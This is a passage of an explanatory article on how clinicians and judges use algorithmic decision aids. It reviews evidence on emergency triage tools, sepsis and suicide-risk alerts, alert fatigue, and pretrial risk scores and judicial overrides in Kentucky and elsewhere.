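UMass Memorial's results are encouraging but rough. Ken Shanahan, a senior director of emergency medicine there, told TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* that the accuracy of ESI levels had risen from around 55% to between 65% and 70%. Fewer patients left without seeing a clinician, though the hospital was running other improvement projects at the same time. Shanahan also described a nurse who disagreed with KATE about how serious a case was, and whose patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The incident won over the staff, but it is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy,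 because people rarely tell stories about patients whom KATE rated as more urgent than the nurse did and who turned out to be fine.

### Who will need a bed

Triage nurses can also predict whether a patient will be admitted, which would let a hospital look for a bed hours before the doctors finish their assessment. If a nurse wrongly predicts admission, the hospital may hold a bed empty while other patients wait for one.

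At six Mount Sinai hospitals in September and October 2024, 574 nurses answered "yes" or "no" to this question at the end of each triage. Nover and colleagues compared their answers for 46,912 visits with the forecasts of a model trained on earlier visits. The nurses did not see the forecasts, so the study does not test how advice changes decisions.

The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, when the researchers counted any probability above 30% as a "yes". Only 19% of these patients were admitted, so always predicting "no" would have been right 80.6% of the time. The share of admissions identified is more informative. The nurses identified 65% and the model 71%, or roughly 540 more patients over the two months, while the model predicted admission slightly less often.

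*Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong et al., 2025) found that nurses in a community emergency department predicted admissions with 85.8% accuracy, higher than at Mount Sinai, but identified only 36.6% of the patients who were admitted. The paper's figures imply that about 14% of patients were admitted, so predicting no admissions at all would have been about as accurate.

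Nover and colleagues then combined the nurses' answers with the model's by a simple vote. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model alone, with the cut-off now at 50%. The researchers question whether keeping a human in the loop is the right approach for this task.

Nurses still supplied useful information. The model's inputs include the ESI level and the triage notes, both of which come from the nurse, and the ESI level was one of its strongest single predictors. The model therefore already had much of what the nurse knew, and the vote added only the rest. The vote also counted a hesitant "yes" the same as a certain one. An earlier study by Cameron and colleagues, which Nover and colleagues cite, found that nurses outperformed a simple scoring tool when they were confident that a patient would be admitted. A combination that used their confidence might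 do better.

Forecasting admissions is also easier to hand over to a tool than triage. The hospital learns within hours whether a forecast was right, and a wrong one misallocates a bed, whereas a triage mistake can delay treatment for a heart attack.

### Responsibility and blame

Nurses are responsible for the level they assign, whatever the tool recommends, and many worry about what would happen after a mistake. At UMass Memorial, experienced nurses were concerned about errors by the software and their own liability. TechTarget reports that managers discussed this with the nurses' union and promised that nurses would have the final say and not get into trouble for overriding KATE.

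Surveys suggest that such promises matter. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that had all used the same tool for at least three months. The tool recommends one of four urgency levels, and the nurse decides. Nurses viewed it more favourably if they felt able to question or override it without blame, found its reasons understandable, or thought it suited their work, and these three links were similarly strong. Fear of clinical errors and legal trouble seemed to make nurses with a good opinion of the tool slightly less willing to keep using it, but that effect was uncertain. The survey measured attitudes only once, so it cannot show that a promise of no blame would change them, and it did not record whether nurses overrode the tool.

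Mao and colleagues interviewed 18 nurses at two other Shanghai hospitals in late 2025. Ten of them had used such a tool. The nurses expected it to save time and apply the same standard regardless of who was on duty. But they were unsure which part of a decision was the tool's and which was their own, and they worried about complicated cases. One said the problem was less a lack of trust than that "we do not know what its judgment logic is". A nurse who has to answer for a decision needs to be able to explain why she accepted or rejected the recommended level.

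Hospitals can also use the records these tools produce to assess nurses. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign inside Inspira Health's emergency department transformation* reports that Inspira Health, which has KATE in all its emergency departments, keeps performance dashboards for individual nurses and uses them to decide who needs more training. A manager there said that departments no longer have experienced nurses in triage every day, and that the data show who needs help with the basics. A new nurse who knows that a dashboard tracks her may find it safer to accept the alert, even when the patient looks healthier or sicker than the record suggests.

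## Hospital alerts for sepsis and suicide risk

A triage nurse sees the tool's recommended level once, while assessing the patient. On hospital wards, software recalculates each patient's risk day and night, and its alerts may interrupt a nurse or doctor who is busy with another patient.

Many hospitals use such alerts to detect sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore have good reason to prefer a false alert to a missed case. But a low threshold produces many alerts for patients who don't have sepsis, and staff begin to respond to fewer alerts, a decline researchers call alert fatigue.

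### How many alerts for each true case

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. It flagged 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. The other counts in the table were calculated by subtraction.

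| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Clinicians who checked every flagged patient would have opened 6,971 records to find 843 cases, about 8.3 records per case. Opening records at random would have taken about 15 per case.

The burden depends on three rates. If a share *p* of patients have sepsis, and the model flags a share *s* of those with sepsis and a share *f* of those without it, then it flags 1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/(*sp*) patients for each one who has sepsis. At Michigan, *p* was 6.6%, *s* was 33% and *f* was 17%, which gives 8.3. If the model performed the same way where 20% of patients had sepsis, the number would fall to about 3, and where 2% did, it would rise to about 26. Most patients on an ordinary ward do not have sepsis, so even a modest false alarm rate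 produces more false alerts than true ones.

The alerts were less useful than the figure of 8.3 suggests, because doctors were already treating most of the patients whom the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. At five minutes per check, that would take more than three hours.

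With numbers like these, even careful staff develop alert fatigue. About 88% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a nurse who checked ten of them would have more than a one in four chance of finding no cases. She has other patients waiting, and she has learned from experience that the next alert is probably false too. But if she skips half of the alerts at random, she still opens 8.3 records for each case she finds, because the remaining alerts are no more accurate, and the share of sepsis cases that alerts bring to her attention falls from 33% to about 17%.

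Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which blames the workload as well as the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. The paper adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when hospitals are short-staffed.

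Epic had reported much better accuracy. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's apparent ability to predict sepsis also came partly from doctors' own suspicions. Its first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The commentary reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

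### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Each health system fits the new version to its own past records. It predicts sepsis as clinicians now define it, a suspected infection with signs of organ damage.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Staff saw only the new version's alerts while the old version ran in the background. At each site, the researchers set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those the old version flagged.

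| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case that begins within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians' first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

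In the third row, each patient is counted once, and an alert is correct if sepsis followed at any point in the stay. This figure is useful to a hospital that wants to put patients on a watchlist. In the fourth row, every score above the threshold is counted, including repeats for the same patient, and a score is correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues conclude that a hospital would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each of these cases. Silencing further alerts on a patient for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the total, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

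The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour until the blood count result arrives. The study therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before then, and they made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases there. Thresholds also don't transfer well between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would catch less than the 60% of cases shown in the table.

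These figures may overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. A false alert that prompted those orders could therefore help get itself counted as correct, much as a foster care score can influence placements. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small. But the hospitals had all used the old alerts before, so there was no period without alerts for comparison.

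Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. The study did not examine whether patients fared better with either version.

### Confirm, dismiss or pause

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) so that staff would answer each alert. When a patient's score triggers an alert, a doctor opens a page in the health record and confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. The page also has a section for the nurse's assessment and one where the doctor can order treatment. It lists the measurements behind the score and marks the most important with a star.

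The version used at the first hospital also waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone. This reduced the warning time somewhat, but doctors there wanted to be able to check an alert against something they could see in the patient.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that staff at five hospitals recorded an evaluation for 89% of the system's 31,591 sepsis alerts, and did so within three hours for 73% of all alerts. They write that staff typically respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts from other systems, unless the hospital assigns people to the task. Doctors confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

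That is a much better ratio than the Michigan test found for Epic's first version, but a doctor's confirmation is a looser standard than a fixed definition of sepsis. The ratio also depends on which patients are included. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) cite a figure for TREWS of 16.7% among patients not already on antibiotics, or about six alerts for each true case.

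Henry and colleagues also interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at the first hospital to adopt TREWS. Staff had disliked the previous alert, which followed simple rules and kept returning even after a doctor recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. They described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes". Most could not explain how its model worked and did not think an explanation would change their decisions, unlike the Shanghai triage nurses who worried about not knowing their tool's logic. They came to trust TREWS by seeing how it performed on different patients and because colleagues or department heads vouched for it.

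Several still worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and that regulators might use the alerts to impose standard treatment even when a doctor disagreed. These are the views of 20 people at one hospital, and Henry and her co-author Suchi Saria had helped develop the score.

### Quick confirmation and survival

A study of the TREWS sepsis alert at five hospitals included 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports this result but warns that confounding may remain because clinicians' responses were not randomised.

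A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose 200 patients with sepsis trigger alerts. Half have obvious symptoms, and 10% of these patients die. The other half have puzzling symptoms that delay diagnosis, and 20% of these patients die. Doctors confirm 80 of the obvious cases within three hours but only 20 of the puzzling ones.

| | Obvious cases | Puzzling cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
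| Confirmed within three hours | 80 (8 die) | 20 (4 die) | 12% |
| Confirmed later or never | 20 (2 die) | 80 (16 die) | 18% |

Mortality is 6 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly, even though the alert has changed nothing. These patients would also get antibiotics sooner, because a doctor who recognises sepsis at the bedside will both confirm the alert and order treatment promptly. A quiet shift would speed up both. In some cases, the doctor may have decided to treat the patient before opening the alert.

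Researchers can adjust for severity, age and other facts in the record, as the TREWS study did, but the record often omits what made a case obvious, such as how the patient looked. Bias could also make the benefit look smaller than it is if doctors confirm the alerts of the sickest patients first. The association may reflect a real benefit, but it cannot show how much of the difference, if any, came from the alert.

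A randomised trial in a Thai emergency department compared a machine learning alert for sepsis with usual care. Staff gave antibiotics within an hour of arrival to 68% of sepsis patients with the alert and about 60% without it, according to the 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. The trial took place at a single hospital, but it is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. Only 3 of the 11 studies in the review covered what happened in practice, beyond diagnostic accuracy.

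### An alert on 45 Saudi wards

The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a trial of a much simpler tool. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which covered 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its alert used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a checklist that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, so the developers didn't need to train a model on past records.

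The trial used a stepped-wedge design, like the one Kaiser Permanente planned for its triage tool. The researchers randomly sorted the wards into nine groups of five, and a new group started using the alert every two months. Before a ward's turn, the software calculated the alert there without showing it to staff. The researchers could therefore compare patients who triggered a visible alert with similar patients who triggered a hidden one. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues had named death in hospital within 90 days as the main outcome in the trial's published analysis plan.

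HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports an analysis of 60,055 patients, about half of them on wards with the alert switched on. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alert. Staff were also more likely to test a flagged patient's blood lactate, which can rise in sepsis, and to order intravenous fluids. One would expect both steps if the alert worked by making staff look at a patient sooner.

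The wards started using the alert in random order, so a ward's start date had nothing to do with how quickly its doctors recognised sepsis. This removes the main problem with the TREWS result. But patients with the alert were mostly admitted later than those without it, and the pandemic began partway through the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis separated the alert's effect from changes over time. Doctors who worked on several wards may also have carried habits from one to another, which would usually make the alert look less effective than it was.

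The alert may also have done harm. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, lists possible overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with the bacterium *C. difficile*, which often follow antibiotic treatment. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest also rose, though cardiac arrests themselves may not have. The summary suggests that better communication between nurses and doctors after an alert may have helped patients.

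The trial compared an alert with no alert, so it cannot show whether a more complex model would save more lives than an alert based on three bedside signs. Epic's model may not have the same effect either, because hospitals differ in how often nurses check patients and in who responds to a warning.

### Filtering alerts with a language model

One way to reduce false alerts is to check the uncertain ones before anybody sees them. The University of California San Diego had been using a sepsis model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments. A before-and-after study had linked its introduction to a 17% relative fall in in-hospital sepsis deaths. COMPOSER reads structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results, but not doctors' notes. Shashikumar and colleagues added a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text, to read the notes when the score is uncertain.

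The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, alerts a nurse whenever the score exceeds 0.75 out of 1. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a positive blood culture. A formula then uses these signs to estimate the likelihood of severe sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure or a pulmonary embolism. In these cases, the nurse receives an alert only if severe sepsis ranks among the five most likely conditions and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

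In a six-week silent test on 754 emergency visits, COMPOSER alone and the combined system both caught 70.8% of sepsis cases. With the combined system, 58% of alerts were correct, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone.

The second figure is probably too favourable because the researchers counted right and wrong alerts by different rules. They counted an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis and the language model ranked it among the top five conditions, but as false only if the patient did not have sepsis and the model ranked it first. If the model ranked sepsis third for a patient with heart failure, the nurse would get an alert that the study seems not to have counted as false.

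Two physician co-authors also reviewed 50 false alerts and agreed that in 31 of them there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert. But the system had already checked the notes for a suspected infection before sending many of its alerts, so the reviewers were partly repeating that check. The alert would have added little if the treating doctor had already written down the suspicion.

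The departments then switched to the new system. The conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (May 2026) reports that clinicians answered 25% to 30% of the old system's alerts with "no infection suspected", compared with 18% to 22% of the new system's. The researchers adjusted for the season, the number of patients and their other illnesses. The median time to antibiotics was 140 minutes before the switch and 112 minutes after, a difference that chance could explain.

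Clinicians rejected a smaller percentage of alerts under the new system, but they received more alerts. The old system produced 2,539 alerts in 20 months, or about 127 a month, and the new one produced 1,978 in eight months, or about 247 a month. Clinicians rejected about 35 alerts a month before the change and about 50 after it. The lower threshold for considering a patient, 0.5 instead of 0.6, may explain some of the increase in alerts. The abstract does not report how many of the additional alerts found sepsis that staff would otherwise have missed, so it is unclear whether staff were better off. Clinicians may also have become more willing to accept alerts because they knew that the software had read the notes.

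### One suicide-risk model, two displays

The sepsis studies compare different models, hospitals and ways of responding, so they cannot isolate the effect of the interruption. A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville isolated it by using one model and changing only the display. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which ran in neurology clinics from August 2022 to February 2023. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but the clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide.

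When a patient checked in, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days from diagnoses, medications, earlier visits and demographic data. If the estimate was 2% or more, as it was at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. In one group, a window popped up over the record and prompted the clinician to assess the patient's risk of suicide. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician moved the pointer over those words.

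| | Pop-up | Passive icon | Same clinics a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to assess the patient | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | Not recorded |
| Notes document an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Clinicians chose to assess the patient about 11 times as often with the pop-up as with the icon. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but that is the odds ratio. Everything the pop-up displayed was also available behind the icon, so the difference came from the interruption.

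The rate of assessments documented in clinicians' notes rose from 8% the year before to 22%. The 42% can't be compared with the 8% because it counts decisions that clinicians entered in the alert. Only about half of the clinicians who chose to assess a patient after a pop-up documented it. Some may have clicked that option only to close the window. Others may have asked the questions without writing a note, since most of the 40 comments that clinicians typed into the alerts were about whether they had screened the patient or had found nothing.

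Clinicians documented assessments at a lower rate with the icon than when the clinics had no tool. The two periods may have differed in other ways, but the pop-ups could be partly responsible. The software randomised visits, so the same clinician could see both displays. A clinician used to pop-ups for high-risk patients might take the absence of one as a sign that the patient was safe. This error of omission would make the icon look worse than it would in a clinic that used only icons. A third group of visits with no display would have helped to test this.

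The 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each, so alert fatigue had little chance to develop. Staff interrupted several times a day would probably act on a smaller share of alerts than the 42% seen here.

Nobody knows whether the assessments helped patients. The researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, or psychiatric emergencies or admissions in either group in the 30 days after each visit, and the trial was too small to detect a difference in suicide attempts. The model's average risk estimate was about 3.3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The assessments cannot explain why there were none, because clinicians carried out so few of them in the icon group. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or the hospital's records missed attempts that other hospitals treated. *Prospective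 Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier test on 77,973 patients, in which the model's accuracy varied by setting, and recommends that hospitals recalibrate the model before using it somewhere new.

If the records are complete, the true rate of suicide attempts among flagged patients was probably below about one in 190. A trial would then need roughly 9,400 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of that rate. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger trial planned among behavioural health patients in three large health systems. Staff there usually begin with a questionnaire that asks about thoughts of being better off dead, and they may end the assessment if a patient denies having them.

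## Bail and sentencing: scores in front of judges

A bail judge who wrongly jails a defendant doesn't find out, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. A nurse who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert, by contrast, usually learns within days that the patient was ill. Because judges learn only of their lenient mistakes, they have a reason to be strict that has little to do with risk.

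### What a bail judge decides

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what terms. The judge can accept a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money, or order the defendant to stay in jail. The legal purpose of bail is to get defendants to court and protect the public with the lightest terms that will work. It is not a punishment, since no court has yet found the defendant guilty.

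Judges often decide bail within a few minutes, and the consequences can be severe. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can cost people their jobs, and defendants in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

Pretrial scores usually forecast whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Researchers call both outcomes pretrial misconduct. A new arrest is only a rough measure of new crime, because police do not catch everyone who offends and sometimes arrest people who have not.

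### Kentucky makes its score mandatory

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. The version in use from March 2011 to mid-2013 was a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, a past misdemeanour conviction 2, a history of drug or alcohol abuse 2, and the lack of a verified local address 2. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the highest score in the "moderate" band. One past felony conviction would add a point and make the same defendant "high risk".

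A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer gave the judge the risk band but not the points, so the judge could not tell a 6 from a 13.

Considering the risk level during these calls had been optional for judges until a new state law required it in June 2011. The law also recommended that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

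The recommendation was far more lenient than judges had been. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate bands, but judges had been releasing only about a third of those defendants without money bail.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. The law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. One likely reason is that some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money anyway.

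The changes also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges "were going back to their prior ways". In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

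### Adding a recommendation to an existing score

The 2011 law did not change the scoring formula. Judges could already be told that a defendant was low or moderate risk, and the law added advice on how to respond. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of advice from the effect of a forecast.

If a recommendation matters only because it tells the judge something about the defendant, the new one should have changed nothing. Albright's alternative explanation is that it changes what a mistake costs the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face headlines and lose an election, while one who jails a harmless person faces nothing similar. In Albright's model, the judge demands money when

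*p* × *M* > *d* × *D*

where *p* is the chance of misconduct if the defendant goes free without paying, *M* is the blame the judge would then face, *d* is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose *p* is 15%, *M* is 4, *d* is 40% and *D* is 1. The expected blame is 0.6 and the expected cost of jail is 0.4, so the judge demands money. If the judge can point to an official recommendation and this halves the blame, the first figure drops to 0.3 and the defendant goes free. The judge's estimate of the risk is 15% throughout.

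Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law, leaving out charges for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. In the low and moderate risk bands, the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to high-risk cases. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

Comparing defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14 gives a sharper test, because the two groups are much alike but only those with 13 came with a recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release a defendant with 13 without money bail. Part of that gap comes from the labels "moderate" and "high" and from a jump in felony records between the two scores. Those differences produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law. Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable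 to the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on a base of 16%.

Some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the law required them to, which complicates the estimate. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label's effect there was about 8 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in roughly 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright found that the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% for cases near the boundary where the recommendation changes.

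This is good evidence that a recommendation has an effect that a score alone does not, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Judges may have gone along because they respected the legislature, or because following the advice meant they didn't have to give a reason. The direct support for the blame explanation is anecdotal. Albright cites reports of New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Online experiments with lay participants cannot settle the matter, because participants don't risk losing an election over their decisions.

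The fading effect also fits this explanation poorly, because judges could still have blamed the law in 2016. Perhaps they learned over time that nobody challenged their overrides. Albright's data can't be used to explain the later decline because they end in June 2013, when Kentucky stopped using this checklist.

### How to grade an override

None of this shows whether Kentucky's judges were right to override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to test whether judges' overrides are right and applied it to 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

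Each judge there received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests, and a recommendation. The tool recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with check-ins. The report also contained facts that the formula did not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes about threats or mental illness. The judges generally decided from this report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

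They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. To grade these decisions, the researchers needed to know what would have happened if the tool had decided, including to people whom the tool would have released and the judge jailed. They worked it out as follows:

1. **Fix the release rate.** A judge who releases 90% of defendants may simply be more lenient than the tool's designers. So the researchers compared that judge with a version of the tool that also released 90%, starting with the lowest scores. Any remaining difference in misconduct comes from whom the judge chose to release.
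2. **Fill in the missing outcomes.** The court's shift system assigns cases to judges almost at random, so all judges see a similar mix of defendants. Suppose the tool would release everyone below a certain score. Among those defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of the people they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at full release, which estimates what would happen if everyone in the group went free.
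3. **Repeat for other cut-offs.** This gives the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges had chosen.
4. **Allow for luck.** Some judges handled few cases, so their own rates are noisy. The researchers used a statistical adjustment to estimate how many judges truly did better or worse than the tool.

The second step is less reliable the further the line has to be extended. Here it does not have to go far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Results were similar when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed either the best or the worst possible outcomes for the remaining defendants.

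### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. Misconduct among the people they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, a difference equal to about 15% of the usual rate. The researchers estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing people at random, but the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly 100%.

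Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. Had they released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free. But the extra 1.5 cases would have come from the 17 people the judges had jailed, a rate of about 9%. If this is right, the people in jail were less risky than the people the judges released. The estimate is imprecise. If the true rate for releasing everybody were a percentage point higher, the two groups would be about equally risky, but even then the judges would have done no better than choosing at random.

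The other 10% of judges beat the tool. Luck does not seem to explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. Misconduct was 3.5 points above the tool's rate in the group of judges who probably did worse than the tool, and 1.5 points below it in the group more likely to have beaten it.

The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar criminal records, so a court that looked only at adherence rates could not tell them apart. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

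The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used the private information in these reports. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely than the better judges to release people whom the pretrial officer had flagged as a threat, although that flag did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and the defendant's finances, and less weight to race.

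The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After they heard a case in which another defendant was accused of a homicide or other serious violent felony while out on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not fall. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants.

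The weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, while the better judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the better judges used information skillfully. But their method treats each defendant's chance of misconduct as fixed once the judge grants release. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions of who was dangerous. A score that only forecasts what happens after release doesn't estimate how much those conditions would help.

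The results changed little when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, or when they weighted each outcome by its cost to society. The share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated machine learning model.

### Two trials of the same assessment

All the judges in that city received the report, so the study compares judges who have a tool with the tool alone and cannot show how well the judges would do without one. Two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use, come closer to showing that.

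The assessment uses age and eight facts about criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new crimes, and a flag for new violent crimes. Each jurisdiction turns these into a recommendation by its own rules. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks numbered the cases in order of arrival and gave the judge a printout of the assessment when the number was even. The table, calculated from the trial's counts, covers 1,891 first hearings from the first 12 months.

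| | Judge without the assessment | Judge with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Release on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The printout made almost no difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. With it, release on a promise rose from 79% to 84% for women and fell from 74% to 72% for men, but Imai and colleagues treat this contrast as suggestive only.

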